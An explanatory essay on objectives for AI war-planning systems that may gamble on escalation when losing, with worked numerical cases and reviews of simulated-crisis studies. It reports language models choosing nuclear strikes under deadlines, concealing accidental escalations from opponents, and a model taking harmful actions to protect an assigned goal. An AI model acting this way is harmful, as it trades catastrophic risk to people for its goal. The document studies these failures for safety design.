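# Risk-sensitive and chance-constrained objectives for AI planners that may escalate when losing

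## The decision problem and the worked case

A risk-sensitive objective ranks uncertain plans by giving bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. A chance-constrained objective selects the best plan among those that keep the probability of a specified disaster within a set limit. Both could be used in AI systems that plan military campaigns or advise governments in a crisis. The obvious instruction for such a system, to maximise the chance of victory, can favour a desperate gamble when the system is losing, because the gamble may be its best remaining chance to win, however much damage it does if it fails. Political scientists call the human version gambling for resurrection.

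Planning systems of this kind already exist, at least as pilots. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a language-model platform from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The US military has tried it in its Indo-Pacific and European commands for wargaming, theatre-level planning and drafting candidate plans.

Five repairs to the objective are worth considering. Concave utility makes each further gain count for less than the one before. Entropic risk gives exponentially more weight to outcomes as they get worse. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores a plan by the average of its worst cases. A chance constraint caps the probability of catastrophe, and a lexicographic escalation limit rules out certain kinds of action before the planner compares the remaining options.

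### Planners, policies and objectives

A planner here means an AI system that chooses a sequence of actions under uncertainty and sees results as it goes. For example, it makes an offer, the adversary answers, the front moves or doesn't, and it chooses again. The textbook model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and, for every pairing of the two, the probabilities of the situations that may come next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines a policy as a map from everything observed so far to an action or a probability distribution over actions. A policy therefore covers more than an everyday plan, because it includes what to do in situations that may never arise, including losing ones.

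A policy determines only a probability distribution over how a campaign ends, because the ending also depends on chance and the adversary. Comparing two policies requires reducing each distribution to a single number, and the objective is to make that number as large as possible. The usual number is the expected score. Each final outcome gets an outcome score, which measures how good it is for the people the planner serves, and the expected score is the sum of these scores weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The success-probability objective, which counts only the chance of victory, is the same calculation with a score of 1 for victory and 0 for every other ending.

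What it means for a planner to have an objective depends on how its designers built it.

In a program that searches, the objective is a few numbers in the code. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero simulates continuations from the current position, favouring moves that look good and that it has explored little, and then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. A neural network supplies the estimates, which it learns from games scored −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Changing those three numbers changes which moves the search favours. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, maximised the probability of winning, which does no harm in Go, where the outcome is a win or a loss, but does in a game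 with draws. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) points out that a tree search that scores only wins gives up once it calculates that it can't win, because it treats a draw the same as a loss. A settlement in a war is roughly like a draw in chess. By contrast, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how the Go program KataGo adds a bonus for the final margin to the value of winning, so that a narrow loss counts as better than a heavy one.

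With reinforcement learning the link is looser, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the designer's reward, and the finished planner's dispositions may not match that reward in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a small maze, gave most of them a second stage of training on another object, and then put them in mazes with two objects to choose from. The 108 agents in the main analysis behaved coherently, in that one preference score per object for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. But a preference for features of the first goal survived a second stage that never rewarded them. These are toy mazes, but the results suggest that adding a risk-averse reward late in training to make a planner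 cautious may leave its earlier goal in place.

A language model gets its goal in words, which specify it still more loosely. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and told them in one scenario that whoever held more territory at turn 15 would take everything, with no partial victory. That instruction is close to a pure success-probability objective, but the model still weighs it against whatever other preferences it acquired in training. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured this weighing in one older open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, two at a time, and then gave it cases in which only a harmful act would save the goal. A simple sum of the importance and severity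 scales explained over half of the variation in choices that were not used for fitting. The model leaned more towards harm when the goal was more important.

A prompt's wording also doesn't determine a single policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times, shuffling the answer options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about nuclear escalation. So for a language model to follow a formula like CVaR, either a separate program has to compute it from the model's estimates, or someone has to train the tendency into the model and then check it.

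### The escalation ladder

Strategists picture the actions open to a state in a crisis as an escalation ladder, with each rung more severe than the one below. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs in 1965, which Payne adapted into a ladder of 30. Eight of Payne's rungs are concessions, from a symbolic one to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. Five run from nuclear signalling to a limited tactical strike, four cover a widening nuclear campaign and its final threats, and the highest is an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Every rung has a number, from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Jensen and colleagues use only five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear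 force, and using nuclear force.

A rung describes an act but doesn't determine its outcome. Payne's simulation modeled this uncertainty by giving each action at the nuclear levels a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming something one to three rungs higher. This matters for the choice of objective because a planner needs a forecast to score actions by their outcomes, but not to follow a ban on certain rungs.

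### The worked case

Suppose a state is losing a war and its planner has three options. CONCEDE means accepting the terms the adversary is offering today. HOLD means fighting at the present level while talks go on. ESCALATE means using more force, such as a limited nuclear strike, in the hope that the adversary backs down. The outcome scores are 100 for victory, 50 for a negotiated settlement, 10 for the adversary's present terms, 0 for defeat and −1000 for a catastrophe such as a nuclear exchange.

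| Option | Victory (100) | Settlement (50) | Present terms (10) | Defeat (0) | Catastrophe (−1000) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCEDE | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| HOLD | 5% | 70% | 0% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 39 |
| ESCALATE | 15% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 10% | −85 |

For HOLD, the sum is 0.05 × 100 + 0.70 × 50 + 0.249 × 0 + 0.001 × (−1000) = 5 + 35 + 0 − 1 = 39. For ESCALATE, it is 15 + 0 − 100 = −85. Choosing ESCALATE over HOLD triples the chance of victory but multiplies the chance of catastrophe by a hundred.

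The 0.1% under HOLD is deliberate. Continuing a war against a nuclear power always carries some nuclear risk, so a planner that tolerated none could only choose CONCEDE.

Campaigns don't usually begin at the losing position, so the case also has a two-stage version. With probability 90%, the war ends in victory with no risk of catastrophe along the way. With probability 10%, the planner reaches the losing position above and faces the same three options. A policy now has to specify, before the war begins, what the planner will do if it reaches that position.

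| Policy, judged at the start | Victory | Settlement | Present terms | Defeat | Catastrophe | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCEDE if losing | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 91 |
| HOLD if losing | 90.5% | 7% | 0% | 2.49% | 0.01% | 93.9 |
| ESCALATE if losing | 91.5% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 1% | 81.5 |

Expected score ranks the three policies in the same order at the start and at the losing position. Seen from the start, the 90% of cases that go well add the same 90 points to every policy, and the scores from the losing position are scaled down to a tenth. An objective is time consistent if a plan it judges best at the start is still best when the later steps arrive. Some objectives lack this property. For example, a 5% limit on the chance of catastrophe would allow the escalating policy at the start, when that chance is 1%, but forbid escalation at the losing position, when it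 is 10%.

### Whose numbers

The scores are illustrative, and choosing them is a political judgment. The government fighting the war, its allies and the people living downwind would each choose different scores.

Under expected score, only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores affect which policy is best. As Grand-Clément notes, adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged. ESCALATE beats HOLD only if catastrophe is scored as hardly worse than defeat (above about −100) and a settlement as hardly better than defeat (below about 14). The success-probability objective meets both conditions because it scores settlement, defeat and catastrophe all at zero.

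A catastrophe score of −1000 may not be low enough. With these scores, a sure settlement is exactly as good as a gamble between victory and catastrophe with a 4.5% chance of catastrophe, which many people would find appallingly high for a nuclear exchange. Lowering the catastrophe score to −30,000 reduces that chance to about 0.17%. But HOLD, with its 0.1% risk, is then worth 10 points, the same as CONCEDE, and any lower score makes surrender to the adversary's terms the better choice. It is therefore hard to find a single scale that keeps the tolerated risk of catastrophe small enough and still ranks HOLD above CONCEDE.

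*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that writing a goal as one scalar reward rules out values that people cannot compare, or cannot measure on a common scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet to fit a scalar reward. One of them, continuity, requires that a break-even gamble like the one above always exists. Preferences violate continuity if no chance of victory could justify any deliberate risk of catastrophe. The paper also shows that maximising one quantity while keeping the expectation of another within a limit can violate continuity. A chance constraint has that form, because a probability is the expectation of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Capping the probability of catastrophe is therefore a different kind of rule from giving catastrophe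 a very low score.

In practice, the numbers are often somebody's default settings. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) scores synthetic military plans as 0.5 times effectiveness, minus 0.3 times cost, minus 0.2 times risk, so a unit of risk counts two fifths as much as a unit of effectiveness. These weights are harmless in a small benchmark that its developers insist is not an operational planner, but using them in a fielded system would mean deciding how much danger to accept in return for military gain.

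### Three tests

In Payne's tournament of 21 games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ran into all the problems that a better objective would have to solve. In games without a deadline, it held back, its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use every time and won six out of eight.

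The most urgent requirement is to suppress long-shot escalation. This happens when the planner picks an escalatory act with a small chance of victory and a substantial chance of catastrophe because its other options are even less likely to bring victory. In the worked case, an objective passes if the planner never chooses ESCALATE, whether it decides at the start of the war or at the losing position.

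A planner that always surrenders also passes this test, so the objective must avoid passivity as well, which means conceding or doing nothing when a modest and worthwhile risk is available. Here, the objective must prefer HOLD to CONCEDE. Whether HOLD's risk is worthwhile depends on the scores, but at 39 points against 10, it would remain so even if the scores shifted somewhat.

Finally, exploitability is the degree to which an adversary who knows the objective can use it to extract concessions. The adversary partly controls the probabilities in the table. By putting missiles on alert, for instance, it could make HOLD more dangerous without improving its offer. Suppose any added catastrophe risk comes out of HOLD's chance of defeat. Each added percentage point then lowers HOLD's expected score by 10 points, and HOLD scores the same as CONCEDE when its catastrophe risk reaches 3%. An adversary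 facing an expected-score planner would therefore have to raise the risk thirtyfold, from 0.1%, to get its present terms accepted. A smaller increase would be enough against a planner whose objective puts more weight on catastrophe.

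## Why maximising the chance of victory leads to escalation

Under the success-probability objective, ESCALATE scores 15%, HOLD 5% and CONCEDE 0%, so the planner escalates. HOLD's 70% chance of a settlement and ESCALATE's 10% chance of catastrophe do not affect their scores.

Raising the catastrophe risk doesn't change the choice. Suppose every failed escalation ended in a nuclear exchange, so that ESCALATE meant 15% victory and 85% catastrophe. Its expected score would fall from −85 to −835, but its chance of victory would still be 15%, so the planner would still pick it. The planner would also escalate for a 5.1% chance of victory, a tenth of a percentage point more than HOLD offers. If no option offered any chance of victory, the planner would be indifferent between surrender and nuclear war.

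The objective also favours escalation at the start of the two-stage campaign, though there the escalating policy leads by only one percentage point. The three policies behave identically in the nine out of ten campaigns that go well, so a developer who never tested the planner in a losing position would miss the danger.

The objective does rather well on passivity and exploitability. It ranks HOLD above CONCEDE, and an adversary gains nothing by putting missiles on alert, because the planner ignores the added risk. But the adversary also can't induce the planner to settle, because even a guaranteed settlement scores zero. Any repair that makes the planner take catastrophe into account also makes it somewhat more vulnerable to threats.

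### Gambling for resurrection

Human leaders sometimes have nearly the same objective. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses a head of state who knows more about a foreign conflict than the constituents do. The constituents can't tell whether a decision to fight was wise when the leader made it, so they judge by the result. The threat of removal deters reckless wars, but it also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to keep fighting after a well-informed public would have stopped, because stopping means losing office.

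In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) studied the fates of leaders after a defeat. Some keep power, some lose it, and some lose it and also suffer exile, prison or death. Leaders of mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population is excluded from it, are likely to meet the worst of these fates whether they lose moderately or disastrously. A worse defeat leaves them little worse off, so they prefer to fight on. Goemans found that wars with a losing mixed regime last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides. In *War and Punishment* (2000), he argues that democracies and outright autocracies have more reason to leave a losing war early.

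*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) turns this into a model in which leaders score 1 for keeping office and 0 for losing it. The war's outcome x runs from 0 to 1, and better outcomes win the leader more supporters. If n people have a say, the leader's chance of surviving is roughly Φ(√n(x − ½)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve is S-shaped, so a leader gains from risk below the midpoint and loses from it above. If n = 200 and the war is heading for an outcome of 0.4, the leader has about an 8% chance of staying in office. A gamble with equal chances of 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome for the country but raises the leader's chance to about 46%. As n grows, the curve approaches the step function used by the success-probability objective.

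Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. By late 1916, its leaders doubted that they could hold out much longer, and they feared that a peace without annexations and indemnities would bring down the monarchy. The campaign might force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably also bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had called the plan an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked where he expected to be by autumn without the submarines. The leadership approved the campaign on 9 January 1917, and less than three months later President Wilson asked Congress to declare war. Goemans and Fey use this case to show that the mechanism operated in one important instance, and they say it can't replace a test on many wars.

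The German leaders would have accepted a peace good enough to keep them in power. Britain could in principle have prevented the gamble by offering better terms, but it preferred to let them gamble. A planner that maximises its probability of success is harder to dissuade with such an offer, because it counts only victory as success.

Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders concede more readily when losing office is less punishing. The equivalent remedy for a planner would be to give different scores to different outcomes short of victory.

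### Bold play

Maximising the chance of victory can lead a player with bad odds to stake everything. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who wants to reach a fixed target and doesn't care how much is left after failing. The gambler stakes some amount at even money at each step and wins with probability p. Dubins and Savage proved that if p is below one half, no strategy is more likely to reach the target than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

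Suppose the gambler has 20 units, needs 100 and wins 45% of bets. Bold play stakes 20 and then, after a win, 40. Two wins bring 80, from which a stake of 20 is enough. If that bet loses, the gambler has 60 and stakes 40, which leads either to 100 or back to 20. Writing q for 1 − p and F for the chance of success from 20, this gives

F = p²(p + q(p + qF)), so F = p³(1 + q) / (1 − p²q²) ≈ 0.150.

The alternative is to bet one unit at a time until the money reaches 0 or 100. The chance of reaching 100 this way is ((q/p)²⁰ − 1) / ((q/p)¹⁰⁰ − 1), or about one in ten million.

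The gap is so wide because every unit staked loses a tenth of a unit on average, and a gambler who makes small bets stakes many more units in total. Siegrist's formulas in *How to Gamble If You Must* imply that the one-unit gambler plays about 200 rounds on average and the bold gambler fewer than two. Similarly, each further month of ordinary fighting in a war of attrition works against the weaker army, so one huge battle gives it a better chance of winning by luck.

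On average, though, bold play reduces the gambler's 20 units to 15. It is the best strategy only because the objective gives 20 units, or even 99, the same value as zero.

When the chance of winning each bet is above one half and the minimum stake is one unit, it is instead optimal to bet one unit at a time. The same objective therefore produces caution when the odds are good and recklessness when they are bad, even if nobody built in a preference for risk.

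The theorem doesn't show that a losing player should always stake everything at once. Siegrist describes infinitely many other strategies that do exactly as well as bold play in the unfair game, some of them much slower. Schweinsberg notes in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that Dubins showed bold play need not be optimal when the chance of winning a bet depends on how much the gambler has. In a real war, a side's chance of winning a battle may well depend on its remaining forces.

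Go programmers once adopted this objective deliberately. In *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, Chen (2004) criticised the usual practice of maximising expected territory, since a win by one point counts as much as a win by a hundred. Chen's program, Go Intellect, had lost a tournament game this way. It was about 20 points ahead and could have secured a threatened group of stones, but it went for more territory and lost the group, then the game. Chen proposed maximising the estimated chance of winning instead. A program that was well behind would then evaluate positions as if it would win every unsettled fight, because that was its only chance. The first results were mixed, because the program estimated that chance poorly when fights were unresolved. Its play did improve when it used the estimate indirectly, for instance to favour attacking moves when behind.

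### What a deadline does

A deadline can make even a favoured player take bigger risks. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, consider a gambler who wins 60% of even-money bets and wants to turn 100 units into 200. One-unit bets make success practically certain but take 500 rounds on average. Staking about a tenth of the current money each time succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds. Bold play, which here means staking all 100 units at once, takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time.

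To find the best stake with T rounds left, they work backwards from the deadline. Let f(i, T) be the best achievable chance of reaching the target from i units. Then

f(i, T) = the maximum over stakes x of p·f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p)·f(i − x, T − 1),

where f is 1 at the target and 0 for anyone still short of it when time runs out. A tiny case is easy to check by hand. Suppose the gambler has 2 units, needs 4 and wins 60% of bets. With three rounds left, the best first stake is 1 unit, which gives a 64.8% chance against 60% for staking both. With two rounds left, staking 1 gives only 36%, because both bets must then win, so the gambler should stake everything. The odds and the money are the same in both situations.

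Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, solved a continuous version, in which an investor divides wealth between a stock and a safe asset to maximise the chance of reaching a goal by a fixed date. The best policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if the stock finishes above a set price and nothing otherwise. The standard formula for replicating such an option shows how much risk this involves. If the safe asset pays no interest, the amount in the stock, as a multiple of the investor's wealth, is

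φ(Φ⁻¹(z)) / (z σ √τ),

where z is wealth as a fraction of the goal, σ is the stock's volatility, τ is the time left and φ is the normal density. With 20% annual volatility and a year to go, an investor who is halfway to the goal holds stock worth about four times their wealth, and borrows the difference. An investor at a fifth of the goal holds seven times. If they are no closer with three months left, both multiples double.

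The choice of deadline is therefore part of a planner's objective. A developer may set the deadline for convenience, as the length of a simulation or the number of moves the planner looks ahead. If it is too short, a planner that could have won by waiting may gamble instead. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games with a deadline at least resembles this, although a language model told to win isn't solving a recurrence.

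### Agents that face termination

A planner can also favour long shots when its objective scores outcomes by how good they are and looks harmless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies survival bandits, in which an agent with a budget makes repeated choices. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it. The process stops when the budget reaches zero, and any loss beyond that point doesn't count against the agent. The agent therefore has limited liability, like the shareholders of a bankrupt company.

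In one example, an AI assistant's budget is its user's patience. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral, or it can give a moderate or an extreme answer. The moderate answer has a 90% chance of satisfying the user and a 10% chance of dissatisfying them. The extreme answer has a 95% chance of satisfying the user and a 5% chance of making them very dissatisfied. The expected rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can't lose more than 10, so both bad outcomes count as −10. The expected values become 1, 8 and 9, and the assistant gives the extreme answer.

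Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a small enough budget, close enough to the end, judges actions only by their good outcomes. With a large budget, it maximises expected reward. With a small budget and a long time to go, it tends to be too cautious and gives up reward to protect its survival. Lengthening the horizon can therefore make a reckless agent more careful, though possibly too careful.

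Making the penalty for the bad outcome larger doesn't help, because −100 and −1,000,000 are both cut off at −10 for the assistant with a budget of 10. The designer can instead raise the reward for other outcomes, but this is guaranteed to make the agent avoid the bad outcome only if some other action shares no outcomes with the risky one. In the worked case, CONCEDE is the only such alternative to ESCALATE, so a designer who wanted that guarantee would have to raise the reward for surrender.

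Limited liability alone wouldn't make the planner escalate in the worked case. Suppose it stops counting losses once its own side collapses, so that catastrophe scores 0, the same as defeat. HOLD is then worth 40, ESCALATE 15 and CONCEDE 10. The planner prefers HOLD because of the value of a settlement, but if HOLD's chance of a settlement fell below 20%, with the difference going to defeat, the planner would escalate. Under the full scores it never would, because ESCALATE's −85 is worse even than conceding.

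The same researchers gave a small version of the problem to five language models, all now superseded. Each model started with $1 and in each round could take a certain $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10, with bankruptcy ending the game. With ten rounds to play, every model took the certain dollar first. With three rounds, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the coin when told to think as long as they needed, and the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning always took the certain dollar. The coin is the better first choice with three rounds, with an expected final budget of $6.88 against $6.50. This was an informal demonstration on a few prompts, but it suggests that better reasoning won't cure the problem, because the models that worked out the better choice were the ones that gambled.

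### Why risk aversion can't repair a two-valued score

Making the planner risk-averse can't prevent escalation while victory remains its goal. If victory scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0, an option's chance of victory, p, fully determines its distribution of scores. Any risk measure that depends only on that distribution must therefore be a function of p alone.

An option with a higher chance of victory, p′, has the same distribution with some of the zeros turned into ones. Any reasonable risk measure is monotone, meaning that improving the score in some cases and worsening it in none can't lower the measure's value. So the value at p′ is at least the value at p, and the option with the greatest chance of victory always ranks first or ties for first. Goemans and Fey make a related remark about their leaders, who are necessarily risk-neutral between keeping and losing office because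 only two results matter to them.

Here is what several measures give in the worked case at the losing position, with victory scored 1 and everything else 0.

| Measure | CONCEDE | HOLD | ESCALATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Any concave utility running from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Entropic risk, risk-aversion parameter 5 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| CVaR, worst 90% of cases | 0 | 0 | 0.056 |
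| CVaR, worst 50% of cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Concave utility doesn't change the ranking of the options because there are only two possible outcomes. Entropic risk reduces the values but keeps their order. CVaR over the worst half of cases gives all three options zero, since each fails more than half the time, so the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. At the start of the two-stage campaign, however, the same measure gives 0.80 for conceding if losing, 0.81 for holding and 0.83 for escalating, so it ranks the escalating policy highest.

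A measure that isn't monotone can avoid the result. One example is the mean score minus twice its variance, which is a simple way to penalise uncertainty. It gives CONCEDE 0, HOLD −0.045 and ESCALATE −0.105, so the planner concedes. But with this measure the planner would also choose certain defeat over a 5% chance of victory with no downside, because the chance makes the outcome less predictable. The measure avoids escalation by making the planner extremely passive, and it still doesn't distinguish a settlement from a nuclear exchange.

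This argument also doesn't apply to rules that use information beyond the score. A limit on the probability of catastrophe requires a forecast that distinguishes catastrophe from defeat, and a ban on certain actions requires a list of them. Someone has to supply this information, because the score records only victory or defeat.

Moving the dividing line does not help either. If catastrophe scores 0 and every other outcome scores 1, then by the same proof every monotone measure ranks CONCEDE first or tied for first, because it is the only option with no risk of catastrophe.

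The outcomes therefore have to be graded before a risk measure can make a difference. Here, one extra grade is enough to stop the escalation. With victory at 100, catastrophe at −1000 and everything else at 0, ESCALATE has an expected score of −85, HOLD 4 and CONCEDE 0. But HOLD's lead is small, and an adversary could erase it by raising HOLD's catastrophe risk from 0.1% to 0.5%. If all five outcomes were scored separately, the risk would have to reach 3%, so giving settlements their proper value makes the planner harder to coerce with threats.

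*Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) connects the two kinds of score by extending Browne's problem to penalise the investor's shortfall raised to a chosen power. As the power approaches zero, the penalty becomes the same for every shortfall, so the investor is again maximising the chance of success. At a power of one, doubling the shortfall doubles the penalty, and higher powers give large shortfalls even more weight.

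Training can create a two-valued score without anyone intending it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on pass/fail rewards earns 1 if its work passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. If the work is a simulated campaign and the check is for victory, the average reward is the chance of victory. The policy with the best chance of victory would still rank first or tie, however averse to risk in that reward a developer made the training algorithm. Such rewards are attractive because a result is easier to check than the wisdom of a decision, which is much the same reason that Downs and Rocke's constituents judge their leaders by results. To give the reward more than two values, the simulator has to record how a campaign failed as well as whether it did, and keep counting the damage after the planner's own side has collapsed.

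## What language models do in simulated crises

Even when a language model is told to win, its other preferences also affect what it does, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it acts when it is losing.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early experiments. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored only escalation, and no country could win or lose, so the results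 don't show how a model reacts to the prospect of defeat.

### Payne's tournament

Payne's simulation, which had winners and losers, consisted of 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously.

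The scoring favoured escalation. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a lead of five points won the game outright. If neither side reached that lead, the side with more territory at the end won. Threatening the opponent's cities gained no more than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. No game could end in a negotiated settlement, and nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose the top rung in the same turn. A model that played only to win therefore had much the same incentives as a planner with the success-probability objective.

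GPT-5.2 didn't behave like such a planner when it had plenty of time. In its four open-ended defeats by other models, it announced restraint and then followed through, which made it, in Payne's phrase, credibly non-threatening. Over the whole tournament it issued 241 conditional threats to Claude's 34, but it often failed to back them up, and its opponents learned to discount them. Its larger share of nuclear power didn't help, because they didn't expect it to use its weapons. In one losing game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably reading its restraint as weakness, but it stayed restrained.

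GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games, and in those eight games the median of the highest rung it reached rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and giving a final warning before a strategic strike). The clearest case is a race for mineral deposits that ended on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that it had no later turn in which to recover. It also reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. A planner that maximises its chance of victory would pick ESCALATE in the worked case for nearly the same reason, though its objective doesn't account for the danger.

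The earlier restraint made the late escalation harder to foresee. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini had just predicted an all-out conventional effort, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened. An adversary that learns early in a crisis that it can safely apply pressure may therefore still be doing so when the planner becomes dangerous.

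Claude had the opposite record. It won all six of its no-deadline games against other models, but only two of the six with a deadline. A losing model can also escalate without a deadline. In one such game, against a copy of itself, Claude was 3.95 points behind by turn 5, about a point from defeat, and reasoned that it couldn't win a purely conventional contest. Two turns later, Claude threatened the copy's cities while the copy made a lesser nuclear threat, and Claude won the game.

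### How much of this was the deadline?

Payne's scenarios with deadlines also described different stakes from those without, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a deadline. The table of GPT-5.2's games shows these differences. On its scale, 450 is a limited tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 is the highest level.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the text said defeat or backing down would mean | GPT-5.2's highest rung | Result against other models |
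|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Allies defect | 125–250 | Lost every game |
| Power transition | None | Decline, or continued subordination | 175–450 | Lost every game |
| Resource race | Turn 15 | No share of the minerals | 450–725 | Won 2 of 2 |
| Standoff | Turn 12 | A major strategic defeat | 850–950 | Won 2 of 2 |
| Regime survival | Turn 20 | The government falls, and its leaders face prison or execution | 725–1,000 | Won 1 of 2 |
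| First-strike fear | Turn 15 | Annihilation | 950–1,000 | Won 1 of 2 |

The regime survival scenario closely resembles the position of leaders in Goemans's mixed regimes, and according to its text, all options must be considered. According to the first-strike text, success requires decisive nuclear action. GPT-5.2 might therefore have escalated in these games even without a deadline. The resource race is better evidence about deadlines, because only minerals were at stake and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both games. Payne describes earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated despite the same warning. This also suggests that the deadline mattered, but Payne gives no figures for those rounds, and two games per scenario are too few to be sure. The behaviour is at least consistent with the theory that a deadline makes gambling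 more attractive.

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from the accident rule. It chose rung 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and a random accident raised each choice to 1,000, so banning only the top rung would not have prevented either war. The only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war was Gemini, once, on turn 4 of a first-strike game. Payne takes GPT-5.2's choices as a sign that its training left it with a real reluctance to choose full nuclear war. That may be right, but it is only partly reassuring, because just one rung lies above 950 and any accident there means full nuclear war. The accident rate was 5 to 15%, a range that includes ESCALATE's 10% risk of catastrophe in the worked case.

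The accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, also misled opponents, who treated them as deliberate. Only the model whose action had changed could tell that it was an accident, and no model ever disclosed this to its opponent, although the prompts suggested considering it.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, writes that losing models "escalated or died trying". The tournament paper offers two explanations. Training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation may lie in the rules. A concession lost territory and couldn't secure a settlement, and several scenario texts warned that backing down would bring further losses,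 so a planner trying to win had no reason to concede, whatever its training. Testing whether these models would accept a reasonable compromise would require a simulation that includes one.

### Goals or training data

A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave quite different results until the researchers changed the goal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries in a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

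League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives and not from the model's disposition. The most relevant feature of Red's instruction is that it counts a compromise on anyone else's terms as failure. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in two ways. Their players could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, and most of their players had no assigned goal. They say they don't know which difference mattered. If moves were still freeform in their third game, it suggests that models can reach nuclear war without a menu that offers it.

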